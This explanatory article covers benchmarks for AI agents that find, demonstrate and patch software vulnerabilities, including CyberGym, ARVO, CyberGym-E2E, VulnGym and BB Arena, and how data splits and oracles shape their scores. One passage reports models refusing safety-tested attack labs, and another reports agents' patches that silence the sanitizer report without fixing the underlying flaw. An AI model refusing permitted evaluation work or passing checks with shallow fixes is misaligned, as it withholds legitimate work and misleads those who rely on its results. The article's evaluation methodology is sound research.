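# Benchmarks for AI agents that find software vulnerabilities: data splits, generalisation and what the scores measure

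## What does a benchmark for vulnerability-finding agents consist of?

A benchmark for vulnerability-finding agents is a set of test cases that measure how well an AI system can find, demonstrate or repair security flaws in software. A typical case consists of a real program with a known flaw, some information about that flaw, and an automatic check of the answer. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a shell (a command line for running programs) and code search. The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent, namely its instructions, tools, memory and limits on steps or cost.

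AI developers use these suites to describe what a new model can do. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which describes a suite of 1,507 known flaws, lists Claude, Kimi and GLM among the models whose system cards (technical documents published with a release) report CyberGym results. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been publicly disclosed in 2026 by November 13, more than double the total for 2025. Nearly all benchmark cases are old flaws with known fixes, but defenders mostly want agents to find flaws that nobody has seen. How much a score on old flaws reveals about an agent's ability to find new ones depends on how the suite was built.

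### Vulnerabilities and their catalogues

The US standards agency NIST's glossary entry *Software Vulnerability* defines a vulnerability as a "security flaw, glitch, or weakness found in software code" that an attacker could exploit. Most bugs fall outside that definition. For example, a misspelt menu is a bug, but it gives an attacker no control over the machine.

Work in this field often refers to two catalogues with similar names. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) lists particular flaws. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, it holds one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, and partner organisations around the world assign and publish the records. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists types of flaw, and MITRE's *CWE List Version 4.20* contains 944 of them. MITRE's *New to CWE* gives the example of CWE-798, hard-coded credentials, in which a developer has written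 a password or key directly into the source code, where administrators cannot change it. If someone discloses such a password in a particular product, that flaw receives its own CVE identifier. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explicitly draws this distinction between a type of flaw and a particular instance of it.

The US government's National Vulnerability Database takes in CVE records and adds details such as severity scores and lists of affected products. It used to aim to do this for every record, but submissions grew by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) announced that from April 15, 2026 it would add details only to entries that meet certain criteria. This could affect benchmarks that use those details to select flaws. CVE-Bench, for example, contains 40 web application flaws chosen from the database because they were rated "critical" in severity.

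A vulnerability usually passes through three stages, which *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) calls discovery, proof-of-concept generation and remediation. First, someone finds the flaw, by automated analysis or by reading the code. Someone then produces a proof of concept (PoC), an input that demonstrates the flaw, usually by crashing the program in a detectable way. Finally, the maintainers write a patch. Producing a PoC takes work even when the flaw is public. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a human expert needs about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report.

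In ordinary security usage, a "zero-day" is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers when somebody finds it. In the "zero-day setting" of benchmark papers, the agent receives no description of the vulnerability, but the flaw is often years old and long since fixed. A "one-day" setting imitates the period after disclosure, when a patch exists but many machines still run the old version.

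### OSS-Fuzz and ARVO

Many suites take their cases from the same source, a collection of bugs found by fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or odd inputs and records which ones make it misbehave. But many memory errors cause no visible misbehaviour, because the program writes a few bytes where it should not and keeps running. A sanitizer solves this by having the compiler add checks that stop the program and print a report when it misuses memory or behaves in an undefined way. AddressSanitizer and MemorySanitizer are two common sanitizers.

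An oracle is the automatic check that decides whether an agent's answer is correct. Sanitizers make a convenient oracle because a script can run the agent's input and look for a sanitizer report, with no human judgement. But a sanitizer detects memory errors and won't report a login page that accepts the wrong password. Suites that rely on sanitizers therefore consist mostly of C and C++ programs, where memory errors are most common. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own suite.

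Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to fuzz open-source projects continuously. As of May 2025, it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to its project page, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*. The service builds each project, fuzzes it with sanitizers enabled, and reports any crash and the input that caused it. It then reruns that input periodically against the newest version, daily for most projects, and marks the flaw as fixed when the crash stops.

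That record contains nearly everything a test case needs, but old software is hard to run again. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and a way to fix it. The source code usually survives, but the other software and files needed to build it change or disappear. The image editor ImageMagick, for example, relies on 15 separate components. The official OSS-Fuzz tool rolls ImageMagick back to the vulnerable version but leaves the components at their current versions, which are no longer compatible with it. Build scripts also download files from addresses that no longer work. In a comparison on historical OSS-Fuzz flaws, existing tools failed to build 63 percent of the old versions.

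ARVO (Atlas of Reproducible Vulnerabilities) restores every component to the version used at the time and redirects addresses that no longer work. It then runs the recorded input on the vulnerable version, which must crash, and on the fixed version, which must not. Mei and colleagues reproduced 81 percent of the flaws in the comparison, while the earlier method reproduced 37 percent. Their collection holds 6,138 vulnerabilities from 311 projects. Each vulnerability comes with two container images, one of the vulnerable version and one of the fixed version. A container image is a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run.

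ARVO also locates the patch, because a daily check gives only a range of candidates. In one ImageMagick case, the only change in the version at which OSS-Fuzz confirmed the fix was an edit to the change log. The real fix was among 14 commits (saved sets of changes) that touched 83 files. To search such a range, ARVO builds the middle version, tries the input, discards the half that cannot contain the fix, and repeats, needing about four builds for 14 candidates.

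Anyone who reads scores from suites built on this collection should know a few things about it.

- Only 221 of the 6,138 cases, under 4 percent, have a link to a CVE identifier. The security label on most of them comes from an automatic OSS-Fuzz judgement about the crash.
- Ten projects supply 35.7 percent of the cases.
- Different inputs can trigger the same underlying flaw, and the collection keeps them as separate cases.
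- The upstream records contain errors. Mei and colleagues found wrong crash or fix data in 1,518 of 10,440, including more than 300 flaws that OSS-Fuzz had marked as fixed and that still crashed the newest version.

ARVO is raw material, too. It comes without tasks or a scoring rule, and a benchmark has to add both.

### One test case, part by part

*Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, a practical guide, describes most suites as having four parts: a target in a sandbox, inputs that set the difficulty, tools, and a grader. The list should also include the budget and the rule for combining individual results, because both affect the score.

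An invented example shows them together. A small program called Seedlabel prints labels for seed packets. It reads a file whose first number gives the length of the plant's name, then copies that many letters into a space with room for sixteen. It doesn't check for longer names, so a twenty-letter name makes it write four letters past the end of the space, an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787). The developers later added a line that rejects names over sixteen letters. That line is the patch, and the missing check is the ground-truth vulnerability, the known flaw that the benchmark case is built around.

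The target program is Seedlabel as it stood just before the patch. The agent is given the source code and one sentence: "The label reader does not check the length of the plant's name." Its tools are a shell, a code search and a command that runs Seedlabel on a file, and its budget is fifty steps. The agent finds the place where Seedlabel copies names, sees that there is room for only sixteen letters, writes a file with a longer name and submits it. The oracle runs both the old and the patched version on the file. The old version stops with a sanitizer report, while the patched version rejects the file and exits normally, so the case counts as solved. If the agent solves 30 of 100 such cases, its score is 30 percent.

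Under this rule, an input that crashes both versions earns nothing, even if it has exposed a second flaw that is perfectly real.

Changing any part of a benchmark can change the score, sometimes by a lot. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 898 tasks in which agents must turn a known flaw into a working attack, set a limit of two hours per task. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks within that limit and on 204 with six hours, as *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* reports. The same guide describes a larger difference from changing the harness. On MHBench, a suite of 40 simulated computer networks, the older model Claude Sonnet 4 captured important data or machines in 3 networks with the best existing harness and in 37 with one that MHBench's makers had designed for such work. Both scores therefore reflect the harness as well as the model.

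### Kinds of task

The word "benchmark" covers tasks that differ in what the agent starts with and in what it has to produce.

| Kind of task | What the agent receives | What success means |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling a function | One function, cut out of its program | The answer "vulnerable" or "safe" matches the label in the data |
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | A small, deliberately flawed program or service | The agent submits the secret string (the "flag") |
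| Reproduction | Code and a description of a known flaw | The agent's input crashes the version before the patch and not the one after |
| Open-ended discovery | Code without any description of a flaw | The agent's input triggers a flaw; suites differ on whether it must be the ground-truth one |
| Exploitation | Code and a known flaw, often with a PoC | The agent gains something the flaw should never allow, such as a protected secret |
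| Patching | Flawed code, usually with a PoC and a crash report | The PoC no longer works and the program still does its job |
| Simulated network | Access to a network of many machines | The agent reaches a critical machine or data store |

Labelling tasks cost the least to run but have the weakest oracle. Mei and colleagues cite a manual check of three large labelled data sets, which found that 60 percent of the labels were correct in DiverseVul, 51.7 percent in CVEfixes and 25 percent in Big-Vul. An agent that disagrees with such a label may well be right. Tasks that require a running demonstration of the vulnerability avoid this problem.

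Capture-the-flag puzzles can be scored unambiguously because a submitted flag is either right or wrong. Cybench, for example, uses 40 puzzles from four competitions, and the first human team to solve each one took between 2 minutes and 25 hours. Wang and colleagues object that such puzzles are designed in idealised settings and often fail to capture the complexity of real projects.

In exploitation tasks, an agent may capture the flag by an easier route than the intended flaw, so the ExploitGym rules also require another AI agent to read the full record of the attempt and judge whether it used that flaw. Shi and colleagues test patches with the project developers' own tests as well as checking that the crash is gone, because a patch can stop the crash by deleting the whole feature.

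Only open-ended discovery tasks test whether an agent can find a vulnerability on its own. In a reproduction task, the description often gives the flaw's type and approximate location, and the agent has to work out how to reach it. That is hard and useful, but an agent that does it well might never have noticed the flaw without the description.

### Training, selection, test and out-of-distribution sets

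A single set of cases is enough to compare finished agents, but developers who use cases to improve an agent, whether by training the model or by rewriting its harness, need several sets.

- The training set holds the cases from which developers improve a model or harness.
- The selection set holds cases that stay out of training but that developers use to choose between versions. Some papers call it the validation, gate or holdout set.
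- The test set holds cases that serve neither purpose and wait for the final measurement. Many papers call it the holdout or held-out set.
- An out-of-distribution set holds test cases that differ from the training cases in a stated way, such as project, date, programming language or class of flaw.

"Holdout" can thus mean either the cases used to choose between versions of a harness or cases kept out of that choice, and scores on the two can differ by several percentage points. Suppose a developer tests ten versions, each of which would solve exactly half of all cases in the long run, on selection sets of 50 cases. Luck alone gives the results a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the results vary independently, the best of the ten will score about 61 percent on average, but it will average only 50 percent on fresh cases. When a paper reports "61 percent on the holdout",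 readers can tell which kind of score it is only by checking whether anybody used those cases to pick the best version.

A public test set can also become a tuning set over the years. Mei and colleagues describe data sets that go stale as researchers, perhaps unintentionally, tune their systems until they overfit, meaning that the systems fit those particular cases better than the problem in general.

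Out-of-distribution test sets usually come from splitting the data by project or by date. A project-disjoint split puts all of a project's cases in either the training set or the test set. This matters for a collection like ARVO, where a random split can put one crash in the training set and another crash from the same flaw in the test set. A temporal split puts older cases in the training set and newer ones in the test set.

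Neither kind of split controls what was in the model's own training data. A model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. A flaw published before that date may be in those data along with its fix, even if the benchmark's makers kept the case out of their own training set. This is called contamination. SCONE-Bench is a suite of 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. To address contamination, it includes a separate subset with only contracts exploited after the models' cutoffs, which for Claude Opus 4.5 meant after June 1, 2025, according to *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*. The subset has 20 contracts, so each one accounts for five percentage points of the score.

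## How are the test cases built and graded?

CyberGym contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 projects. Wang and colleagues built it almost entirely by script from OSS-Fuzz records, and outsiders have since checked every task. ARVO supplied 1,368 of the vulnerabilities, which date from before August 2024. Wang and colleagues gathered the other 139 themselves to bring the suite up to date and include more flaws from after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

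### From a fuzzer's record to a test case

Each case goes through four steps.

1. **Find the patch.** A script searches the commits of the last day before the crash stopped, by halves as ARVO does, for the first one on which the recorded input no longer triggers the flaw.
2. **Build two versions.** The script compiles the code from just before that commit and from just after it, both with sanitizers.
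3. **Write the description.** GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rephrases the developers' commit message as a description of the flaw. Its instructions are to keep the names of functions and files, drop issue numbers, leave out how to repair the flaw and add no ideas of its own. The median description is 24 words long.
4. **Filter.** The script reruns the recorded PoC on both versions and drops the case if the flaw doesn't reproduce. It also drops cases that share a patch, and cases whose stack traces (the chain of function calls active at the crash) show that they exercise nearly the same program.

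GPT-4.1 also judges whether a commit message is good enough to use. The message must describe the flaw or its fix in a full sentence, or else identify where the flaw is, and it must not cover several fixes. "Fix illegal memory access" fails because it is too vague. "RawDecoder::decodeUncompressed(): sanitize bpp" would tell most readers very little, but it passes because it names a function.

Two of the makers checked 300 of these judgements by hand, 150 acceptances and 150 rejections. Six of the accepted cases lacked the information needed to locate the flaw, and ten of the rejected cases would have been usable. They also checked that the rewritten descriptions kept the technical content of the commit messages. That check could not show whether a commit message was about the same flaw as the recorded crash, and in some cases it wasn't.

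The median program in the suite has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code, while the median patch changes seven lines in one file. The cases are unevenly spread across projects, with ten projects supplying 38 percent of them and GNU Binutils, a set of programming tools, supplying 103 on its own. Wang and colleagues recalculated their results with every project weighted equally and reached the same conclusions.

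### Four levels of information

CyberGym can present the same case at four levels, numbered from hardest to easiest.

- Level 0 gives the agent only the code from before the patch.
- Level 1 adds the description. This is the main setting.
- Level 2 adds the crash report that the recorded PoC produced, with its stack trace.
- Level 3 adds the patch and the patched code, as in a one-day setting.

The description makes a large difference. In 2025, GPT-4.1 in the OpenHands harness reproduced 3.5 percent of the flaws without it (level 0) and about 9 percent with it (level 1). Agents have since become far better at level 1, but no later result shows that the two levels are interchangeable.

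At level 1 the agent can try as many inputs as it likes on the old version to see whether they crash it, but it gets no results from the patched version. Hitting the wrong flaw therefore gives the agent the same signal as hitting the right one, and it has to tell them apart from the crash report and the source code. Wang and colleagues' original instructions also told the agent to stop as soon as it had triggered a crash.

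### What the differential oracle accepts

To pass in CyberGym, as in the Seedlabel example, the PoC must crash the old version but not the patched one. This is called a differential oracle because it compares two runs. Wang and colleagues take a pass to mean that the PoC reproduces the flaw that the patch addresses. That is usually true, but the two crash results don't show which flaw the PoC triggered.

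| What the agent's input triggers | Before the patch | After the patch | Verdict | Correct as a test of reproduction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The described flaw, fully repaired by the patch | Crash | No crash | Accepted | Yes |
| The described flaw, by a route the patch left open | Crash | Crash | Rejected | No |
| A different, real flaw present in both versions | Crash | Crash | Rejected | Yes, but a real finding earns nothing |
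| A different, real flaw that the newer version also happens to fix | Crash | No crash | Accepted | No |
| Nothing in the old version | No crash | Either | Rejected | Yes |

The rule rejects some real findings. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 759 of the agents' inputs crashed a patched version. Thirty-five of those also crashed the newest version of the program, and the team traced them to nine vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. This is especially a problem at level 0, where the agent has no description of the patched flaw.

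The same experiments exposed 18 patches that had not fully fixed the flaws they targeted. In those cases, Wang and colleagues replaced the patched version with the first version that fully fixed the flaw.

In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) estimated how often the oracle accepts an input that triggers the wrong flaw. They ran Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 on all 1,507 tasks at level 1, with one attempt of up to four hours per task and no web access. The oracle accepted 1,286 of its answers, or 85.3 percent. An accepted input counted as a hit if its crash matched the recorded one in type and in the top three project functions in the stack trace. Otherwise, they used another model, deepseek-flash, to judge from the crash reports and source code whether the two crashes had the same cause.

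By this procedure, 1,187 of the accepted inputs triggered the right flaw, 89 triggered a different one, and 10 left too little evidence to tell. Counting only those that triggered the right flaw lowers the score to 78.8 percent. Fewer inputs were wrongly rejected. Of 149 inputs that crashed both versions, 20 had triggered the right flaw in the old version and 124 had triggered another.

One wrongly accepted input was for HarfBuzz, a text layout library. The recorded flaw is in code that reads a particular kind of font table. The agent's file contained no such table and crashed a different font parser instead. It passed because the developers had also fixed that parser between the two versions. GLM-5.3's input for rawspeed, a library for camera images, was wrongly rejected. The patch added a missing check for red and blue pixels but not for green ones. The input crashed the old version in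 the recorded place, but it received no credit because it also crashed the patched version, apparently through the green pixels.

These verdicts come from a single run of a single model, and Ding and Wu acknowledge that no human has independently checked most of them, so the 78.8 percent is best treated as an estimate. Still, a gap of six or seven points matters more when agents score between 80 and 90 percent than it did in 2025, when the best agents solved about a fifth of the tasks.

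Some of the errors come from the tasks themselves. Ding and Wu found inconsistent materials in 338 of the 1,507 tasks (22.4 percent). In 205 of these, the patched version still contains a flaw that fits the description. In another 110, the description and the patch both concern a different flaw from the one in the recorded crash. GLM-5.3 passed 70 of those 110 tasks, and 28 of the 70 inputs hit a different flaw, perhaps because the agent followed the description. Correcting the materials would not remove all the errors, since 39 of 1,052 accepted inputs also hit a different flaw in tasks where the audit found no inconsistency.

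The figure of 205 depends partly on what counts as one flaw. In OpenSC, software for smart cards, the developers corrected an unsafe loop in one function but didn't fix a similar loop in another function until later. Ding and Wu treat this as one flaw with an incomplete fix. It could equally be counted as two flaws, the first of which was completely fixed, and the problem would then be a description broad enough to cover both. Ding and Wu concede that this boundary is uncertain. Their labels otherwise seem fairly stable, since a blind review of 90 tasks on which two rounds of AI labelling had agreed overturned only two labels.

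At level 1, the agent sees the description but not the recorded crash, so an input that fits the whole description is a reasonable answer even if it doesn't match that crash. Ding and Wu recommend that a benchmark state whether the agent must find the one recorded flaw or any flaw that fits the description.

### CyberGym-E2E's filters and stages

CyberGym-E2E requires the agent to find, demonstrate and repair a flaw in a single task. To grade the repair, Shi and colleagues need working tests from the software's developers, which rules out many cases that would have been good enough for reproduction alone.

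| Filter | What a candidate needs to pass | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Clean patch | An identifiable fix whose commit message is informative and concerns one issue | About 1,400 |
| Working builds | Both versions compile, and the recorded PoC crashes only the old one | About 1,200 |
| Test suite | An AI coding agent can find, build and run the developers' tests | About 800 |
| Expert review | The tests run properly and cover the vulnerable code | 615 |

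The first filter removed roughly half of the original pool. Human experts accepted 74 percent at the last filter. Shi and colleagues have kept running the pipeline since then, and the suite now has 920 tasks from 139 projects.

Many of the flaws date from when the projects ran on older systems such as Ubuntu 16.04, which can't run current agent software. The pipeline therefore moves each case to a newer operating system and checks that the PoC still crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one.

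Grading has four stages, and an agent must pass each one to reach the next.

- **S1:** the agent's PoC crashes the unpatched program.
- **S2:** the agent's patch stops that crash.
- **S3:** the developers' tests still pass after the patch.
- **S4:** the agent's patch also stops the crash from the ground-truth PoC.

An agent that passes S3 has succeeded. S4 is a diagnostic that indicates whether the agent dealt with the ground-truth vulnerability or some other flaw. Unlike in CyberGym, any sanitizer crash passes S1, with no comparison against the developers' patched version, so an agent that finds, demonstrates and fixes an unexpected flaw gets full credit. Counting S3 rather than S4 as success has a large effect on the headline score. GPT-5.4, for instance, passed S3 on 65.9 percent of the 920 tasks and S4 on 22.2 percent.

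Shi and colleagues grade patches by what they do rather than by their similarity to the developers' own. Many good patches repair the same cause in a different place, so comparing the text would reject most of them. However, grading by behaviour also lets some shallow patches pass. A small fraction of the agents' patches added a check at the line where the sanitizer reported the crash and left the underlying mistake unfixed.

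The end-to-end task is open-ended discovery, but the instructions give the agent some help. They state that the code has a vulnerability, name the folder to search, list the kinds of memory error to look for and explain how to find the function through which test inputs enter the program. In contrast, someone auditing software in use doesn't know whether it has a vulnerability.

### What the source of the cases leaves out

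Both suites include only flaws that a fuzzer reached and a sanitizer detected. The developers must also have fixed the flaw and described the fix reasonably well, and a script must still be able to build the program years later. The suites leave out other flaws, however common or serious.

The largest gap is bugs that don't trigger a sanitizer. Shi and colleagues list logic bugs, injection flaws (where a program treats a user's text as a command), concurrency bugs and web security issues as classes that need a different oracle. Wang and colleagues defend the narrower scope by citing reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla in which memory errors make up more than 70 percent of high-severity vulnerabilities. That is a good reason to care about memory errors, but these companies maintain browsers and operating systems that contain a lot of C and C++, so the figure has little bearing on the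 typical web application.

Flaws that fuzzers miss are arguably a more important gap. Large open-source projects already run fuzzers continuously, so their maintainers would most like an agent to find what the fuzzers have missed. A suite made from fuzzer discoveries can't directly measure that ability. The cases are not trivial. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that fuzzers took a median of 324 days to reveal vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects. But a single input to an existing test program triggers each of these flaws, and half of CyberGym's recorded PoCs are no longer than 259 bytes. The collection would not include a flaw that appears only after a particular series of requests from two different users.

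Filtering also removes projects that would not build or whose tests would not run. CyberGym-E2E lost about a third of its remaining candidates when the coding agent tried to get the tests working, and roughly a quarter of the rest at expert review. The remaining projects are presumably better maintained than average. The effect on scores is hard to guess, because neglected projects may have flaws that are easier to find but may also be harder to patch without breaking something. The remaining tasks are also unevenly distributed, with five projects supplying 36 percent of the 920.

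### Cases from security advisories

Test cases can be built without sanitizers by starting from published advisories and having people mark where the flaw is. In *VulnGym*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) began with 3,632 reviewed, high-severity GitHub advisories covering 1,579 projects. They kept only advisories published between November 2025 and April 2026, to avoid the models' training data, and only those for projects with more than 10,000 GitHub stars. They also had to establish which version of the code was vulnerable. This left 184 advisories from 23 projects.

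An advisory can describe a flaw that attackers can reach by several routes, so the 184 advisories became 408 entries. Each entry records an entry point where outside data or requests come in, a critical operation where the harm happens, and the path through the code between them. For example, in Open WebUI, an interface for chatting with AI models, text from a saved prompt passed through several components and ended up in a web page as live code, a flaw that no sanitizer would have reported.

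Two reviewers checked every entry independently, and a third, senior reviewer settled disagreements. The reviewers agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87. Cohen's kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement.

In VulnGym's main task, the agent receives the code and the advisory's title and description. The task is therefore closer to locating a known flaw than to discovering one, although Ji and colleagues call it end-to-end detection. The agent can read and search files but can't run the program. An answer counts as correct if its entry point and its critical operation are both in the right files and within five lines of the marked places.

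Grading by location makes web flaws testable, but unlike a PoC, pointing at the right lines doesn't show that a flaw is exploitable. An agent can also fail despite understanding the flaw, if it points six lines too far away or names a valid route that the annotators did not record. Among 347 failures that Ji and colleagues analysed, 103 had at least one end of the route in the correct file but neither end on the correct lines. Some of those agents may have been nearly right. The main scores also don't penalise false alarms, because they count only how many marked flaws the agent found.

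Ji and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and harness on the 31 hardest advisories, those with the longest paths. The best combination, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenHands, located seven of them (22.6 percent). The same model in Claude Code located three (9.7 percent), a gap of only four advisories. The test left out the strongest proprietary models, so these results don't show the limit of what agents can do in late 2026.

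*Vul4Py* (2026), a benchmark for repairing Python code, uses tests instead of crashes or line numbers to check whether a flaw has been fixed. The tests come from developers, who sometimes add one that demonstrates the vulnerability when they fix it. Each of these tests must fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the fixed one, and the project's ordinary tests must pass on both. People also check that the new test concerns the reported flaw, since a commit can include unrelated test changes. This method confirms the vulnerability by running the code, without needing a sanitizer, but it excludes every fix that came without a usable test.

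### Planted flaws

Benchmark makers can also write the flaws themselves and put them into real software. The largest example is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final of August 2025, in which seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours.

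The 48 scored challenges used 24 projects from OSS-Fuzz and contained 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organisers wrote most of the vulnerabilities by hand, basing them on older flaws, so that they could not have been in any language model's training data. In 32 challenges, the system received a recent change to the code and had to find what was wrong with it. In the other 16, it had to search the whole project.

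Planting flaws lets the organisers choose what to test. They covered 34 CWE types, including path traversal (tricking a program into opening files it should keep private) and command injection. They also know exactly where each flaw is, which avoids the confusion over commit messages. However, although the surrounding code is real, flaws written on purpose may differ from those developers introduce by accident, and 63 hand-made flaws are too few to show how much that matters.

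*ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on one finalist's system, reports that inputs triggering real flaws already present in the original code did not score here either.

The scoring was stricter than CyberGym's in two ways. The organisers tested each patch against every team's PoCs, so a patch that blocked only its author's input was likely to fail. They also deducted points for wrong answers. A system lost almost none of its points on a challenge if 90 percent of its answers were right, but 13 percent if only 40 percent were.

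### Private targets

Building new targets and never publishing them is the most thorough protection against contamination. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* reports on one such suite of 100 private web applications and APIs (interfaces that other programs call), based on the organisation's own security research. The agents get no source code or hints, so they must probe each target from outside.

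Each target, or lab, has four steps, from the first break-in to the completed attack, and an agent solves the lab only by proving that it completed all four. A step counts as proven only if the lab's own checker detected the action and the agent's record contains the exact evidence specific to that copy of the lab. A lucky guess or false report should fail at least one of these checks. Agents get a second attempt at labs they fail. By late November 2026, the best agent had solved 22 of the 100 labs.

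Some models refuse to attack anything even in a test, so BB Arena leaves a model out of its ranking if safety refusals stopped it in more than 10 of the 100 labs. This rule excluded 11 of the 31 configurations it tested. The rule is sensible because refusals don't show how capable a model is, but the ranking may therefore be missing some of the most capable models.

Private targets take a lot of labour to build, and *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2026) gives a rare figure for how much. SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours, or over 260 per program, writing its 19 private programs and the disguises that make them harder to analyse. They compiled the programs with different disguises to produce 262 versions and 1,572 graded tasks, all based on the same 19 programs.

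Secrecy also makes a benchmark harder to check. Ding and Wu could find the faults in CyberGym because anyone can download its descriptions, patches and programs. Outsiders can't inspect BB Arena's labs, so they have to trust that the labs work as intended. They also have to trust that the labs stay private, and BB Arena separately offers black-box labs to AI developers as training material.

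## How much does the way the data are split change the result?

The effect of a split is easiest to see in classifiers that read one function and label it vulnerable or safe. These classifiers take little compute to train, so researchers have split the same data in several ways and compared the results. Published scores fall by about 2 to 42 points out of 100 when the test moves from familiar projects to unseen ones, though the split is not the only cause.

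### F1, the usual score

Accuracy is a poor measure here because most code is safe. If 100 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable, a classifier that labels every function safe is right 90 percent of the time but finds none of the vulnerabilities.

Researchers therefore usually report F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the classifier finds). Suppose a classifier flags 150 of the 1,000 functions, and 60 of those are vulnerable. Its precision is 60/150, or 0.40, and its recall is 60/100, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

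F1 = 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / (0.40 + 0.60) = 0.48

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a classifier that flags everything doesn't get a high F1 unless most of the code is vulnerable. One that flags nothing gets an F1 of 0.

F1 also depends on how rare the vulnerable functions are. The classifier in the example wrongly flagged 90 of the 900 safe functions, or 10 percent. With the same error rates on 100 vulnerable and 4,900 safe functions, it would still find 60 flaws but raise 490 false alarms, and its F1 would drop from 0.48 to 0.18. This complicates several of the comparisons below. F1 scores here are on a scale from 0 to 1, though some papers print them as percentages, and a "point" means 0.01.

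### Five ways to divide the same data

| Split | How it works | What the test score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance decides whether a case goes into training or testing | Performance on more code from the same projects and years |
| Project-disjoint | No project appears on both sides | Performance on a project that was absent from training |
| Temporal | Older cases for training, newer ones for testing | Performance on later flaws, often in familiar projects |
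| Deduplicated | A script removes near-identical cases before the split | Performance on similar code, without credit for recognising copies |
| Unseen class of flaw | Whole families of CWE types appear only in the test set | Performance on kinds of flaw that were absent from training |

Random splits tend to give the highest scores because code within a project is repetitive. Suppose the developers of Seedlabel had copied their faulty name reader twice, to read the variety and the grower, and changed only the variable names. A random split could put two of the three functions in the training set and one in the test set. A classifier could then label the third correctly because it resembles the other two, without having learned anything about length checks. It could also learn that Seedlabel functions with a certain name prefix are often vulnerable, which would not help it with other programs.

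Preparing the data can create even more duplicates. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) examined classifiers such as VulDeePecker, which cuts code into short slices and replaces most names with placeholders like VAR1. This often makes slices from different places identical. After such preparation, duplicates made up 62 to 69 percent of three older data sets that consisted largely of artificial or simplified code. In the paper's own collection of functions from Chromium and Debian, VulDeePecker's preparation raised the share of duplicates from 0.6 percent to about 26 percent.

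Information can also leak from the training set to the test set when no code is copied. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) measures this leak in a different task, predicting whether a line of code will soon be deleted. It uses concordance, which is roughly how often a model ranks two lines in the right order, with 0.5 as chance. Concordance was 0.83 when the researchers split the lines by file, about 0.75 when they split by the commit that added them, and 0.72 when they trained on the past and tested on the future. Lines from one commit share much of their context and fate, and a split by file puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. Vulnerability data have the same structure, since one commit often repairs several functions.

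### Where the concern came from

Later papers usually cite a 2022 journal article by Chakraborty and colleagues for the warning that published scores are too high. The team tested four classifiers, whose own papers had reported F1 scores as high as 0.85, on functions from Chromium, Debian, FFmpeg and QEMU. With their original training, the classifiers' F1 was 73 percent lower on average than reported, and after retraining on the new data it was 54 percent lower. VulDeePecker's F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.12 on the Chromium and Debian functions, and retraining raised it only to 0.16.

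Those drops come from comparing one data set with another. When the team retrained the classifiers, it split the data at random in each of 30 runs, so the 54 percent drop does not measure the difference between a random and a project-disjoint split, though later papers have sometimes cited it that way.

### JavaVulBench

*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) provides the most direct comparison, using all five splits of one data set. The data set contains 30,637 Java methods (functions) from 1,740 CVEs and more than 700 projects. Of these methods, 5,281 are vulnerable, 4,964 are the patched versions of vulnerable methods, and the rest are presumed safe. The temporal split trains on CVEs from before 2023 and tests on those from July 2023 onwards.

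They fine-tuned four models, meaning that they trained existing models further on cases from the data set, and obtained these F1 scores:

| Split | UniXcoder | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.446 | 0.422 | 0.343 | 0.341 |
| Project-disjoint | 0.298 | 0.000 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Temporal | 0.171 | 0.000 | 0.097 | 0.335 |
| Unseen class of flaw | 0.345 | 0.118 | 0.159 | not reported |

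Every model scored highest on the random split, but how far scores dropped on the other splits varied by model. UniXcoder and GraphCodeBERT lost far more on later flaws than on unseen projects, while DeepSeek-Coder lost most of its score on unseen projects and almost nothing on later flaws.

Szolnoki and Antal write that moving from the random to the project-disjoint split reproduces on Java the gap of 15 to 40 points that they say Chakraborty and colleagues found. In their own table, GraphCodeBERT lost about 9 points, UniXcoder about 15, DeepSeek-Coder 28 and CodeBERT 42, which fits that range only loosely.

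CodeBERT's F1 of zero also makes it look worse than it is. The model gives each method a probability of being vulnerable, and the harness flags any method above 0.5. In the unseen projects, CodeBERT labelled every method safe. But its PR-AUC, which summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds, was 0.347, against 0.346 for UniXcoder. CodeBERT ranked the methods about as well as UniXcoder did, and a lower threshold would have given it a respectable F1.

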